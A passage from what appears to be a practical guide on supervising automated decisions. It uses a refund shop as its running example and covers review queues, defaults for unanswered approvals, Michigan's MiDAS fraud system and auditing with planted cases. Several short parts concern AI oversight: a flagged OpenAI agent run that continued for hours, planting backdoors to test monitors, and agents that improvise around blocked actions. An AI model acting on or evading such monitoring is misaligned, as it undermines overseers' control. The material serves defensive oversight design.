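A box for confirming that the reviewer has checked the claim adds little, because she can tick it without looking. Jarmak recommends questions that require evidence. A reviewer can answer "When did the courier last scan the coat?" in a few seconds with the record open, but would find it hard to answer without it. Reviewers may still learn to type anything that lets them continue, so the shop should compare some of their answers with the courier's record.

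Asking for more information should be easy too. If sending a question to the customer counts against a reviewer's daily total, she has a reason to guess.

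## Deciding what happens when nobody responds

A good screen doesn't help if nobody is looking at it. The coat claim may arrive behind forty others, or after the reviewers have gone home, and the system then needs an instruction for what to do with the $180. It will need that instruction more often if reviewers are slow to answer.

### Why answers come late

The shop's five reviewers each finish 20 cases an hour, or 100 in total. Even when only 90 cases arrive an hour, queues still form because cases arrive at uneven intervals and some take longer than the average three minutes. When several arrive together, some have to wait, and the reviewers can't recover the minutes they spent idle earlier.

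The standard queueing model, Erlang C, assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate and that review times vary randomly around their average. It gives the average time before a reviewer picks up a case:

average wait = C ÷ (s × m − λ)

Here *s* is the number of reviewers, *m* is the number of cases each finishes in an hour, and λ is the number of cases arriving in an hour. *C* is the chance that every reviewer is busy when a case arrives:

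C = B ÷ (1 + a + a² ÷ 2! + … + a^(s−1) ÷ (s−1)! + B)

where a = λ ÷ m and B = (a^s ÷ s!) × s ÷ (s − a)

With 90 arrivals an hour, *a* is 4.5 and *C* is 0.76. The team can finish ten more cases an hour than arrive, so the average wait is 0.76 ÷ 10 hours, or 4.6 minutes.

| Cases arriving in an hour | Chance of having to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 24% | 21 seconds |
| 80 | 55% | 1.7 minutes |
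| 90 | 76% | 4.6 minutes |
| 95 | 88% | 10.5 minutes |
| 98 | 95% | 28.5 minutes |

Going from 90 to 98 cases an hour makes the average wait six times as long. The shop plans to give the team 600 cases in six hours, or 100 an hour, and at that rate the queue never settles. But 50 of those cases are random checks that can wait. The other 550 come to about 92 an hour, with an average wait of just under six minutes.

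At 98 cases an hour, a sixth reviewer would cut the wait from 28.5 minutes to 1.5. The team would then be idle for about 18% of its shift. That spare time keeps the waits short, though a manager might see it as waste.

The model covers only the hours when reviewers are at work. If all five work the same six hours and claims arrive evenly day and night, about 410 of the 550 cases arrive while nobody is reviewing. A claim that arrives just after the shift ends waits 18 hours. Staggering the shifts would probably shorten that wait more than reviewing faster would.

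### Limiting the queue

Suppose the courier's tracking feed fails and 300 claims go to reviewers at once because the delivery record is missing. If 90 other cases still arrive every hour, the team can clear only ten of these claims an hour. Clearing all 300 would take 30 hours of reviewing, or five working days. With 60 other cases an hour, it would take seven and a half hours.

Reid and colleagues include "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they examine in multi-agent systems. An organization can detect this early by monitoring the length of its review queue, as AWS recommends in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. It can also limit the queue's length. If reviewers finish 100 cases an hour and the organization wants an answer within 30 minutes, no more than 50 cases should be waiting.

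When the queue reaches 50, the shop can slow the agent down by having it hold off on new claims that will probably need a reviewer and continue with those it may settle alone. Customers with large claims still wait as long, but the agent leaves no work half-finished, and the reviewer doesn't receive a three-day-old delivery record. Slowing down helps more with a coding agent, because it generates its own approval requests and makes fewer of them when it pauses.

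The shop can also send fewer cases to reviewers. It should drop the random checks first, then the claims where a review is expected to help least. Claims that meet a fixed trigger, such as a refund to a different card, should still go to a person however long the queue is. If those rules loosened automatically when the queue grew, a gang could flood the team with doubtful claims and then submit the ones it wanted paid.

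### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had a surge of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says a car may occasionally request confirmation before crossing. Autonomous Vehicle International specifies that a human provides this confirmation.

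The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the number of requests jumped. The backlog delayed some answers, which added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo doesn't say how many requests it received, how many people were answering them or how long the cars waited, so we can't tell how many of the stopped cars were waiting for a person.

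Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. But the number of requests can grow with both the size of the fleet and the size of the outage. If ten times as many cars drive on the same streets and a power cut covers ten times the area, about 100 times as many cars meet dark signals. Erlang C would badly underestimate the wait because it assumes that requests arrive independently.

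The requests had a common cause, so one decision could have replaced many of them. Waymo is now sending its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Similarly, the shop could have one manager decide how to treat all 300 claims affected by the courier's failure. But a mistake in a shared decision affects every car or every claim.

During the outage, Waymo also paused its service and directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Unlike a refund waiting in a queue, a car waiting in a junction blocks traffic and perhaps an ambulance.

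### Five possible defaults

A designer can choose among five defaults for a case that nobody answers. For the missing coat, they would work like this:

| Default | What happens to the claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The shop keeps the $180 and leaves the claim open | An honest customer may wait indefinitely |
| Reject | The shop closes the claim, and the customer has to start again | The customer pays for the shop's lack of staff |
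| Proceed | The shop pays the $180 | Fraud succeeds whenever the team is busy |
| Pass to another person | A team leader receives the claim | The team leader may not answer either |
| Take a limited safe action | The shop gives $180 in store credit, which it can cancel until the customer spends it | The customer may need the money to buy a coat elsewhere |

Holding a case keeps things as they are, so the effect of a hold depends on what was happening before. If software proposes to stop someone's disability payments, a hold lets them continue. If it proposes to start payments, a hold leaves the applicant without them, which may be as bad for her as a refusal and gives her no decision to appeal.

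Passing an unanswered case to someone else only postpones the choice of a default, because that person may not respond either. If the system escalates 700 claims a day to a team that can review 600, and the other 100 go to a team leader, the leader needs five hours a day to review them at three minutes each. The team leader's cases therefore also need a deadline and a default that applies if the leader misses it.

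### When going ahead costs less than waiting

The choice between paying and holding can be calculated from three quantities. As in the escalation formula, *p* is the chance of a wrong decision and *L* is the loss it causes. *D* is the cost of delaying a correct decision.

expected loss if the shop proceeds = p × L

expected loss if the shop holds = (1 − p) × D

So the shop should proceed if:

p × L < (1 − p) × D

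In the example where software ranks the claims, 70 of the 600 escalated decisions are wrong, so *p* is 11.7%. If a delay costs $5 in lost goodwill and extra emails, the shop should pay only when a mistake would cost less than about $38. For a coat claim, where a mistake would cost $200, the shop should hold the payment as long as the delay costs less than about $26.

The *p* in this formula has to be the error rate among escalated cases. The system's overall error rate is only 1%, which would put the break-even loss at $495. A shop that used the overall rate would pay the coat claim automatically, even though the shop had escalated that claim because it looked risky.

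*D* should also include only the delay still to come, because neither choice can give back the days the customer has already waited. Suppose each day of delay costs $5. On a Friday evening with the team due back on Monday, waiting costs about $15, so the shop should hold the coat claim. If the whole team is away for a week, waiting costs $35 and the shop should pay now. Using a timer to pay every claim on the sixth day bases the decision on past delay instead, although a long wait may be a sign of more delay to come.

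The formula assumes that the reviewer will catch the mistake when she looks. If she catches only 60% of mistakes, holding prevents 60% of the loss, and the break-even loss rises from $38 to $63.

For refusals, however, *D* is close to zero, because the shop loses almost nothing by making a correct refusal a day later. The formula therefore never lets a refusal go ahead without a reviewer's response. The delay does hurt a customer who is owed money, but a wrong refusal would hurt her more.

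Some harms, such as a shop sending a customer's home address to a violent former partner, have no sensible figure for *L*. The expected loss is also the same for a 1% chance of losing $1 million as for a certain loss of $10,000, though a small shop might survive only the second. And where the law requires a person to decide, an unanswered request doesn't count as a person's decision, however expensive the delay.

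The estimate of *p* can be wrong just when the shop relies on it. A break in the courier's feed fills the reviewers' queue and also makes the system's decisions less reliable. If half of the affected decisions are wrong, the break-even loss falls from $38 to $5. If the default is to pay after two days, the shop could also pay out $45,000 at once on 300 claims averaging $150. It therefore needs a daily limit on default payments, well below its limit for ordinary refunds.

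### Timeouts in current tools

Claude Code originally ended an unattended run after its automated checker repeatedly blocked its actions. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's documentation, the default had changed so that the blocked action didn't run but the agent kept working.

Several other settings also reject by default. One mode, meant for unattended work, blocks any action that needs approval, so the run never waits for an answer. Claude Code also denies an action if the checker fails to return a verdict, for example because it timed out. After ten responses in a row without a verdict from Anthropic's server, Claude Code can end the agent's turn.

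Rejecting an action and letting the agent continue suits a long job with many independent parts, because one unanswered request doesn't waste the whole night. It works less well when each step depends on the one before. An agent that can't install the package it needs may write its own replacement, and in the morning the programmer finds a different program from the one she asked for. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions, so it may guess when it's unsure.

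Other tools let the developer choose what happens. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes approvals that can stay open for months or years. In its examples, the software sends a reminder after four hours, alerts a manager after 24 hours and stops waiting after seven days. The guide suggests then escalating or rejecting the request.

Cloudflare's basic example waits seven days for someone to approve an expense, then processes the expense without checking that an approval arrived. Another example in Cloudflare's guide treats a timeout as an empty answer. If the software does handle timeouts that way, a developer who copied the basic example would pay expenses that nobody had approved. An auditor should let a test request expire and see what happens, because a developer can create a default by leaving out one line of code.

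AWS lists approval steps with no timeout or fallback as a design error, because an agent can stall indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or using a safe default. In AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, that default is typically to block the operation.

The same guidance warns of a default that developers might miss. One AWS service regularly checks that an agent is still responding and ends the session after 15 minutes without a reply. If the agent can't reply while it waits for a reviewer, the session can end before the reviewer responds. The developer can avoid this by running the wait separately, so that the agent can keep replying to the checks.

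These documents describe what the tools can do or what their makers recommend. They don't include measurements of how often approvals expire or how much harm each default causes.

### The driver who does not take over

Car regulators have had to set a default for drivers who may have only seconds to respond. United Nations (2020) Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car but can ask the driver to take over. According to the text reproduced by MarkLines, an automotive data service, the system must be able to bring the car to a stop if the driver doesn't respond appropriately. The driver can override the system at any time. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the UN lists 57 parties to it.

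This is a limited safe action, because the car neither continues its journey nor switches itself off. A draft Indian standard from ARAI, the country's automotive research association, calls it a minimum risk manoeuvre. Under that draft, the system also performs it after a severe failure, when there may be no time to ask anyone.

To make a response more likely, the UN regulation also requires the system to suspend anything the driver is watching on the car's own screens as soon as it prompts the driver to take over. An approval system could similarly interrupt a reviewer's routine cases when an urgent one is about to expire, but it would have to do so rarely or reviewers would learn to ignore the interruptions.

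Stopping is also risky, because a stationary car on a fast road can cause a crash. In 2022, regulators adopted amendments that raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimum risk manoeuvres (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). A default designed for one slow car in one lane may need to change when the car can go faster, or when many cars stop at once, as happened in San Francisco.

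### When the person affected does not answer

Organisations also set defaults for the people they make decisions about. Unlike the reviewers and drivers discussed so far, who have a duty to respond, these people may not know they have been asked a question. Michigan's unemployment agency set such defaults in MiDAS, a system it used to decide fraud cases automatically from October 2013 to August 2015.

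MiDAS looked for discrepancies between the wages that employers reported and the benefits that people claimed. US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, a ruling in a lawsuit over the system, sets out what followed:

1. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire.
2. Claimants who had chosen online correspondence had ten days to answer, and those who used paper had 14.
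3. If no answer came, the agency's rules produced a finding that the claimant had knowingly misled it.
4. The claimant then had 30 days to appeal.
5. After that, MiDAS demanded repayment with a penalty and interest. If the claimant didn't pay, it intercepted tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from wages.

MiDAS had no means of judging intent. Claimants who responded were also found to have committed fraud if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they indicated that they had not intentionally given false information.

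The questionnaire didn't warn people that not responding would count as fraud, although the agency's previous form had. CSG, a consulting firm, had advised the agency to make the form clearer so that people wouldn't think it was voluntary. CSG wanted the agency to find fraud more readily, but also recommended that an examiner review the system's proposed decisions.

The case of Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, shows why a claimant might not reply. She had stopped claiming benefits in 2013, and the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014. She said she hadn't seen it, and she admitted to deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits. The deadline for replying was ten days, but the agency waited more than a year after posting the questionnaire before it found that she had committed fraud and charged her $34,475, of which $28,380 was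 a penalty. It had time to telephone her before making that finding.

The agency sent Kristen Mendyk's questionnaire to an address where she no longer lived. It later took almost $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages, and kept collecting after some of its letters came back as undeliverable. Mendyk accepted that she should have updated her address and had reported a wrong amount, which she called a mistake. She later admitted the fraud in a settlement with the agency, so a failure to reply doesn't prove innocence either.

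### The state's own error figures

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that in August 2017 the state finished reviewing 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed.

| How the agency had decided the case | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Begun by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

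The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. An earlier review had found an error rate of 93%, according to the Associated Press (2017). That rate came from a smaller group of 22,427 cases, of which 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

In most of the reversed cases, the state said, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to defraud anyone. In those cases, the agency might have been right to ask for the benefits back, but it had no basis for the penalty.

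The 85% also doesn't measure the harm from the rule about silence, because the agency didn't report separately on people who had failed to answer. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives some of the reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases that had involved staff. In 72% of them, the agency had spread someone's wages evenly over a whole quarter and wrongly concluded that the person was working while claiming benefits. In 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, the new information was already on file but had arrived after the decision.

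Those last two groups come to about 1,500 cases in which waiting longer or trying harder to reach someone could have changed the result. They also help explain why involving staff didn't prevent more of the errors. Employees could follow the same rules as the computer, so an unanswered questionnaire was treated as fraud whichever of them made the decision.

Stephen Geskey, who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against its rules for finding fraud and that nobody acted on his advice, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. In September 2015 the US Department of Labor told the agency that people must have a chance to rebut an accusation before a finding of fraud, and that an automated system may not make that finding. By then the agency had switched off the automatic decisions.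 Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the replacement, in which trained staff decide every fraud case and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information.

The courts never fully settled whether the old procedure was constitutional. The district court found the questionnaires inadequate, but in 2023 an appeals court gave two supervisors immunity without deciding that question (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, FindLaw). The judges noted that the four remaining claimants had received notices and had 30 days to protest before the findings became final. None had lost benefits they were still receiving.

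Not responding again counted against some claimants when the state settled another lawsuit for $20 million. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Deadline is Monday to return forms in lawsuit against UIA* (2024) warned people to return a signed form by 19 August 2024 or risk losing their payment. The agency publicised the consequence this time, but someone who had moved house could still miss the form for the same reason she had missed the questionnaire.

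### Silence as consent

An agency has to attach some consequence to not replying. Otherwise, anyone could block a fraud investigation by throwing away the letters. Most people would also accept that a shop can eventually close a customer's claim if she ignores three messages about a missing photograph.

An agency can decide a case on the evidence it has without treating silence as an admission. If an employer's weekly records show that someone worked while claiming benefits, the agency can ask for the money back whether or not she replies. Those records may not show whether she lied or misread the form, and her silence is weak evidence of either. Michigan's default treated silence as an admission of intent, the one part of the accusation for which the system had no evidence.

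A missing reply is weaker evidence of fraud when many honest people also fail to reply. Suppose a system flags 1,000 people, of whom 10% have committed fraud. If 60% of the fraudsters and 40% of the honest people ignore the questionnaire, the group that doesn't reply will contain 60 fraudsters and 360 honest people. Only 14% of that group are fraudsters, slightly more than the 10% among everyone flagged. If just 2% of the honest people ignored it, the group would contain 60 fraudsters and 18 honest people, so 77% would be fraudsters. An agency can find out which situation it is in by telephoning a random sample of the people who didn't reply.

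A reviewer's silence is even weaker evidence about the case, because it depends mainly on her workload. The best argument for treating silence as approval is fairness to the person waiting, since an office that can delay an application indefinitely can refuse people without giving a reason. If applications are approved automatically after 30 days, the office bears the consequences of its own delays and has a reason to hire more staff.

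When silence counts as approval, a wrong approval may harm people outside the organisation that failed to answer. If a safety inspector doesn't answer in time, the people who later use the building face the risk. Applicants who know the deadline can also send their weakest cases when the office is busiest. Approval by silence is therefore easiest to defend when a mistake is small and reversible and its consequences fall on the organisation that failed to answer.

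Either way, the log should record "no response" and never "approved". Otherwise an auditor will count claims nobody looked at as human-reviewed, and the approval rate will rise whenever the team falls behind.

### The refund shop's defaults

The shop can now set a different default for each reason a case is waiting. The time limits are invented.

| Why the case is waiting | What happens if nobody answers |
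|---|---|
| Random check of a claim the system could settle alone | The system's decision takes effect after an hour, and a reviewer checks it later |
| Refund above $100 | Hold for two days, then pass to a team leader; a manager gets a daily list of anything older than four days |
| Different card, or a second refund on the same order | Hold, and never pay by default |
| Proposed refusal that needs judgement | Hold, and never refuse by default |
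| Customer hasn't answered a question | Send a reminder by another channel, then close the claim after 30 days; the customer can reopen it |

The claims picked for random checks can go ahead because the software has ranked them as safe. Their error rate is 0.32%, which puts the break-even loss at more than $1,500.

On the second day, the shop should send the customer whose coat is missing a message saying that a person still has to look at her claim and giving a date for an answer. If the shop needs a photograph or a new address from her, the message should say what will happen if she doesn't reply. If the shop closes the claim because she didn't reply, it should record only that reason, so that the system doesn't treat her as a suspected fraudster the next time a parcel goes missing.

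## Testing whether the supervision works

The refund shop has written its rules, stop conditions, screens and defaults, but it doesn't yet know whether they work. A limit may not be connected to the system it is supposed to stop, as at Knight Capital, or a reviewer may be approving everything. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that declaring human oversight doesn't prove it exists. An auditor can find out by triggering each control and checking what happens.

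### The auditor's five tests

1. *Replay the rules on past claims.* The auditor runs last month's claims through the policy boundary without paying anything and counts how many the system allows, escalates and blocks. She adds awkward cases, such as a refund of $100.01, three $90 claims from one customer and a request to use a function nobody has listed.
2. *Trigger every stop condition.* On a copy of the system, she sends refused payments until the twelfth one in an hour should halt it. She then repeats the drill on the real system at a quiet hour, with one instance running, and tries the manual stop at night as well.
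3. *Leave approval requests unanswered.* She submits one test claim for each of the shop's defaults. After the deadline, she checks where the money is, who received the claim and whether the log records "no response".
4. *Plant test cases.* She hides claims with known errors among the reviewers' real ones.
5. *Sample the decisions that ran without review.* She picks some of them and has someone decide them again from the evidence.

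A replay can't show how customers would react to a new rule. It also misses mistakes that nobody discovered at the time, so the auditor should include some claims that someone has since checked carefully.

As part of the third test, the auditor should reject a test refund and then try to make the agent pay it anyway. This checks whether the approval gate is effective. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory one, which records a rejection but leaves the action possible.

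A drill should time every stage of a stop. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides the delay into the time a monitor takes to raise a flag, the time before a person looks at it and the time that person takes to fix the problem. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If the shop's hourly limit failed while a fault was paying out $60,000 an hour, the same delays would lose the shop $18,000 before review began and $168,000 by the time the payments stopped.

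The response to an alarm can also fail to fix the problem. In the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, no response to a reported problem removed the mistake. A drill that ends when the alarm sounds would not test whether the response works.

### False guns in real suitcases

Airports have long used planted test cases to check their screeners. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's real bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the machine immediately shows whether the image was false, and the screener then examines the bag again without the false image. A message also appears when a screener misses one (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*).

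The images measure detection and also make threats appear more often on screen, which should help screeners notice them. Airports typically add the images to 1–4% of bags. In the EU, screeners who score too low must take extra training.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones. Reliability here means the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance.

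| Reliability | Suggested use | Images per screener, average | Images per screener, last six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | First indication, or comparing groups | 125 | 189 |
| 0.8 | Minimum for decisions about individuals | 214 | 324 |
| 0.9 | Preferable for decisions about individuals | 481 | 728 |

Reliability grew with the number of images as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts:

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

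Here *r* is the current reliability and *k* is the new number of images the screener sees divided by the current number. Doubling the number from 125 to 250 raises reliability from 0.7 to 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or 0.82.

The airport needed more images in later years because most screeners scored near the maximum, which left little difference between them to measure. The screeners may have improved, or learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

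They also compared the scores with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The odds of finding the item rose by nearly half with each standard deviation increase in a screener's score. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, less than their scores on the false images suggested. Scores on planted cases can therefore be used to rank reviewers or detect a decline, but they can also exaggerate how much reviewers catch.

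Some false images are too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them. About a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected into bags.

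Covert tests can mislead too. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), an independent contractor's tests found that the Transportation Security Administration's own covert tests probably overstated its screeners' performance. GAO said in 2019 that one possible reason was that the local test coordinator sometimes stood at the checkpoint and might have alerted the screeners.

Weaknesses can remain unfixed for years after tests find them. Defense Daily quotes GAO as saying that the agency's inspectors had submitted nine vulnerabilities for correction since 2015, and that the formal process had resolved none of them by September 2018. The shop's auditor should work outside the refund team, and each failed test should have a named person responsible for the repair and a date for completing it.

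### Fifty planted refunds

The shop can build planted claims from its past mistakes by changing the names and dates. For example, it might plant a claim for a missing coat with the system's recommendation to pay, even though the courier has a signature for the delivery. After the reviewer decides, the payment system has to cancel the payment and leave it out of the daily totals.

If the shop plants ten wrong claims a day, they make up 1.7% of the team's 600 cases, a share within the airports' range. After a week it has 50 results. Suppose the reviewers stopped 30, a catch rate of 60%. The usual 95% interval is:

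q ± 1.96 × √(q × (1 − q) ÷ n)

With q = 0.6 and n = 50, the margin is 13.6 percentage points, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. The threshold for escalating a $200 coat claim, which is 2.5% at a catch rate of 60%, would then be between 2.0% and 3.3%. This estimate is accurate enough for planning, but not for detecting a modest decline. If the team stopped 25 of the next 50, the drop from 60% to 50% could easily be chance. Four weeks of results would narrow the margin to about seven points.

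The results are much less precise for individual reviewers. With ten cases each, a reviewer's result has a margin of error of about 30 points. Airport screeners needed 214 cases for a reliability of 0.8, which would take each refund reviewer five months at two cases a day. Refund reviewers may need more or fewer cases, depending on how much they differ from one another, but a manager clearly can't rank five people on one week's results.

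The auditor should also submit some correct claims to measure how often reviewers refuse them. The airport system in Buser and colleagues' study only added threats, so it couldn't measure this properly.

The auditor can measure the reviewers' catch rate by putting planted cases straight into the review queue, or test the whole system by submitting them as new claims. The shop's ranking escalates 70 of every 100 wrong decisions, so with reviewers who catch 60% of those, the shop would stop about 42 of every 100 planted errors submitted as new claims.

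Pistillo and colleagues propose the same test for AI companies, which would plant deliberate flaws, such as a backdoor in code, and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They know of no published test of the companies' own reviewers, although outside testers have checked the monitors. Clinical laboratories already have to take a similar test, in which they process samples whose results an outside body knows. Pistillo and colleagues caution that people and models may behave differently when they suspect a test, so the measured detection rate is probably higher than the real one.

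### Sampling the decisions nobody reviewed

Planted cases contain only mistakes that somebody thought of, so the auditor also has to examine real decisions. Of the 9,400 refund decisions that ran without review, suppose 30 are wrong. If she draws a random sample, the chance that it contains none of them is approximately:

(1 − sample size ÷ 9,400)^30

For a sample of 300, this is 0.968^30, or 38%. A clean sample is therefore an ordinary result even when the system makes mistakes every day. To find the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, she can divide 3 by the sample size:

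| Random sample | Chance of finding none of the 30 | Highest plausible error rate if the sample is clean | Wrong decisions a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73% | 3% | 280 |
| 300 | 38% | 1% | 94 |
| 900 | 5% | 0.33% | 31 |

Checking a sample of 900 claims takes 45 hours at three minutes a claim. The shop already checks 50 random claims a day, so it can collect the sample in 18 working days if the system doesn't change in the meantime.

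These figures hold only if the auditor catches every mistake in the sample. If she catches only 60%, a sample of 300 appears clean 56% of the time, and the highest plausible error rate rises to about 1.7%, or nearly 160 wrong decisions a day. The auditor should spend more than three minutes on each sampled claim, or have two people decide it independently.

She can find more mistakes by sampling the risky claims more heavily. Suppose the 940 unreviewed claims with the highest risk scores contain 18 of the 30 mistakes. If she takes 200 claims from that group and 100 from the other 8,460, she should find about four mistakes instead of one, and the chance of finding none falls from 38% to about 1%.

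The results then need weighting by group size. If all four mistakes in the 300 sampled claims came from the risky group, 4 ÷ 200 × 940, or about 19 mistakes a day, is a better estimate than the 125 a day implied by the unweighted error rate of 1.3%. Finding no mistakes in the 100 claims from the larger group is only weak evidence that mistakes are rare there, because an error rate of up to 3% is still plausible.

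If the shop cares most about money, it can make each claim's chance of selection proportional to its amount. A $90 claim is then nine times as likely to enter the sample as a $10 claim. If the 9,400 daily claims average $40, they total $376,000, and a sample of 300 with no mistakes rules out mistakes worth more than about 1% of that, or $3,760 a day. For a refused claim, the auditor should use the amount claimed, since the amount paid is zero.

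The auditor should record how serious each mistake was and when someone found it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends this for work that AI systems produce, distinguishing defects found during review from those found later. If most of the shop's mistakes surface only after customers have their money, its reviewers are missing them or checking the wrong claims.

### What the routine figures can show

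Audits are occasional, but the shop's software produces figures every day. Each of them is useful for some questions and misleading for others.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | A sudden change in the claims or the reviewers | Whether anyone read the claims |
| Override rate | How often reviewers disagree with the system | Whether they were right to disagree |
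| Time per case | Reviews too short for anyone to have opened the evidence | Whether a long review was careful |
| Queue age | Whether claims are about to reach their default | Whether the decisions are good |
| Complaints | Harm that customers notice and report | Wrong payments, or harm to people who stay silent |
| Reversals on appeal | Mistakes in the cases people appealed | The error rate among everyone else |

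A low override rate can result from a good system or an inattentive reviewer. Suppose two teams each review 600 escalated decisions a day. The first team receives six wrong decisions and stops all six, while the second receives 60 and also stops six. Both have an override rate of 1%. If an auditor plants 50 wrong decisions in each queue, the first team should stop nearly all of them and the second about five.

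*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for supervising AI systems that write and test software, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It treats a reviewer who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes as not reviewing. That is fair over a long period, but over a short one a careful reviewer may have no mistakes to catch. If one escalated decision in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who handles 600 cases in a week has a 55% chance of seeing no mistakes.

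A high override rate is ambiguous too, since reviewers may be overturning correct decisions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests looking at the quality of overrides and whether reviewers could change the outcome. The shop can have a second person decide a sample of both overridden and approved cases without seeing the first reviewer's choice.

Time per case is most useful when it changes. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, a four-month field study of airport screeners, found that they detected a steady share of threats under low and average loads, but worked faster and detected a smaller share when the load was high. If the shop's average review falls from three minutes to 90 seconds on busy days, it should compare the catch rates on busy and quiet days before treating the faster reviews as an improvement.

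Complaints and appeals miss the errors that nobody contests. People may not know how to object, or may fear that objecting will count against them. Customers who receive money by mistake seldom complain. Suppose the shop refuses 1,000 claims, 50 customers appeal and 25 win. Half of the appeals succeeded, but the error rate across all refusals could be 2.5% or far higher. Michigan reversed most of the computer's fraud findings that people had never appealed, and a count of successful appeals would have missed all of those mistakes.

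### When to change the boundary

Suppose the shop wants to raise the limit for missing-parcel refunds from $100 to $125. At a catch rate of 60%, the escalation threshold for a $125 loss is 3 ÷ (125 × 0.6), or 4%. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the system's error rate on claims between $100 and $125 is below 4%. If she checks 75 of these claims carefully and finds no mistakes, the highest plausible error rate is 3 ÷ 75, or 4%. A test that allows one mistake needs about 120 claims. She should choose the number of claims before she starts, because adding more until the result looks good makes a false pass more likely.

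The evidence covers only missing parcels, and a good record on those is weak evidence that the system can judge a photograph of a broken mug. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within a class of action, without using evidence from one class to justify wider authority in another.

Fraudsters may also change their claims once they learn the new limit. The shop should approve the increase for a month, compare the results with the month before, and restore the old limit automatically unless a manager renews the change. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would have the shop record who raised the limit each time.

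Wei You Pan argues in The Business Times that a checkpoint where reviewers rarely intervene may still be necessary for audit or accountability. The rare interventions can also be valuable in themselves. If a shop's reviewers stop one refund to a stolen card each month, their approval rate will be close to 100%, but the shop may still want to keep the check.

The shop should need less evidence to tighten a rule than to loosen one. If the agent sends one customer's address to another, the shop should block that action at once and investigate afterwards. For smaller problems, it can decide in advance what will trigger a tighter rule, such as two wrong payments of the same kind in a month's random checks. Every tighter rule adds cases to the queue, so the manager must also check that the team can handle them.

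Earlier test results may stop applying when part of the system changes:

| What changes | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Model or its instructions | Past claims, planted claims submitted as new ones, and a fresh sample of unreviewed decisions |
| Tools or connected systems | Rules for unlisted actions, stop conditions and the handling of missing data |
| Volume or type of claims | Limits, false stops, waiting times and risk scores |
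| Reviewers or their screens | Planted cases and unanswered requests |

When a model is updated, the auditor can run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 past claims and check the ones they decide differently. If there are 80, checking them takes four hours and shows whether the new version is better or worse on those claims. This comparison misses any mistake that both versions make, so she still needs to check a random sample.

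### Keeping reviewers able to decide

Reviewers can lose skill when software does most of the work. The shop would notice this during a halt, when it needs them to decide urgent claims by hand. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that screeners need regular computer-based training to maintain their detection performance, and international rules require this training.

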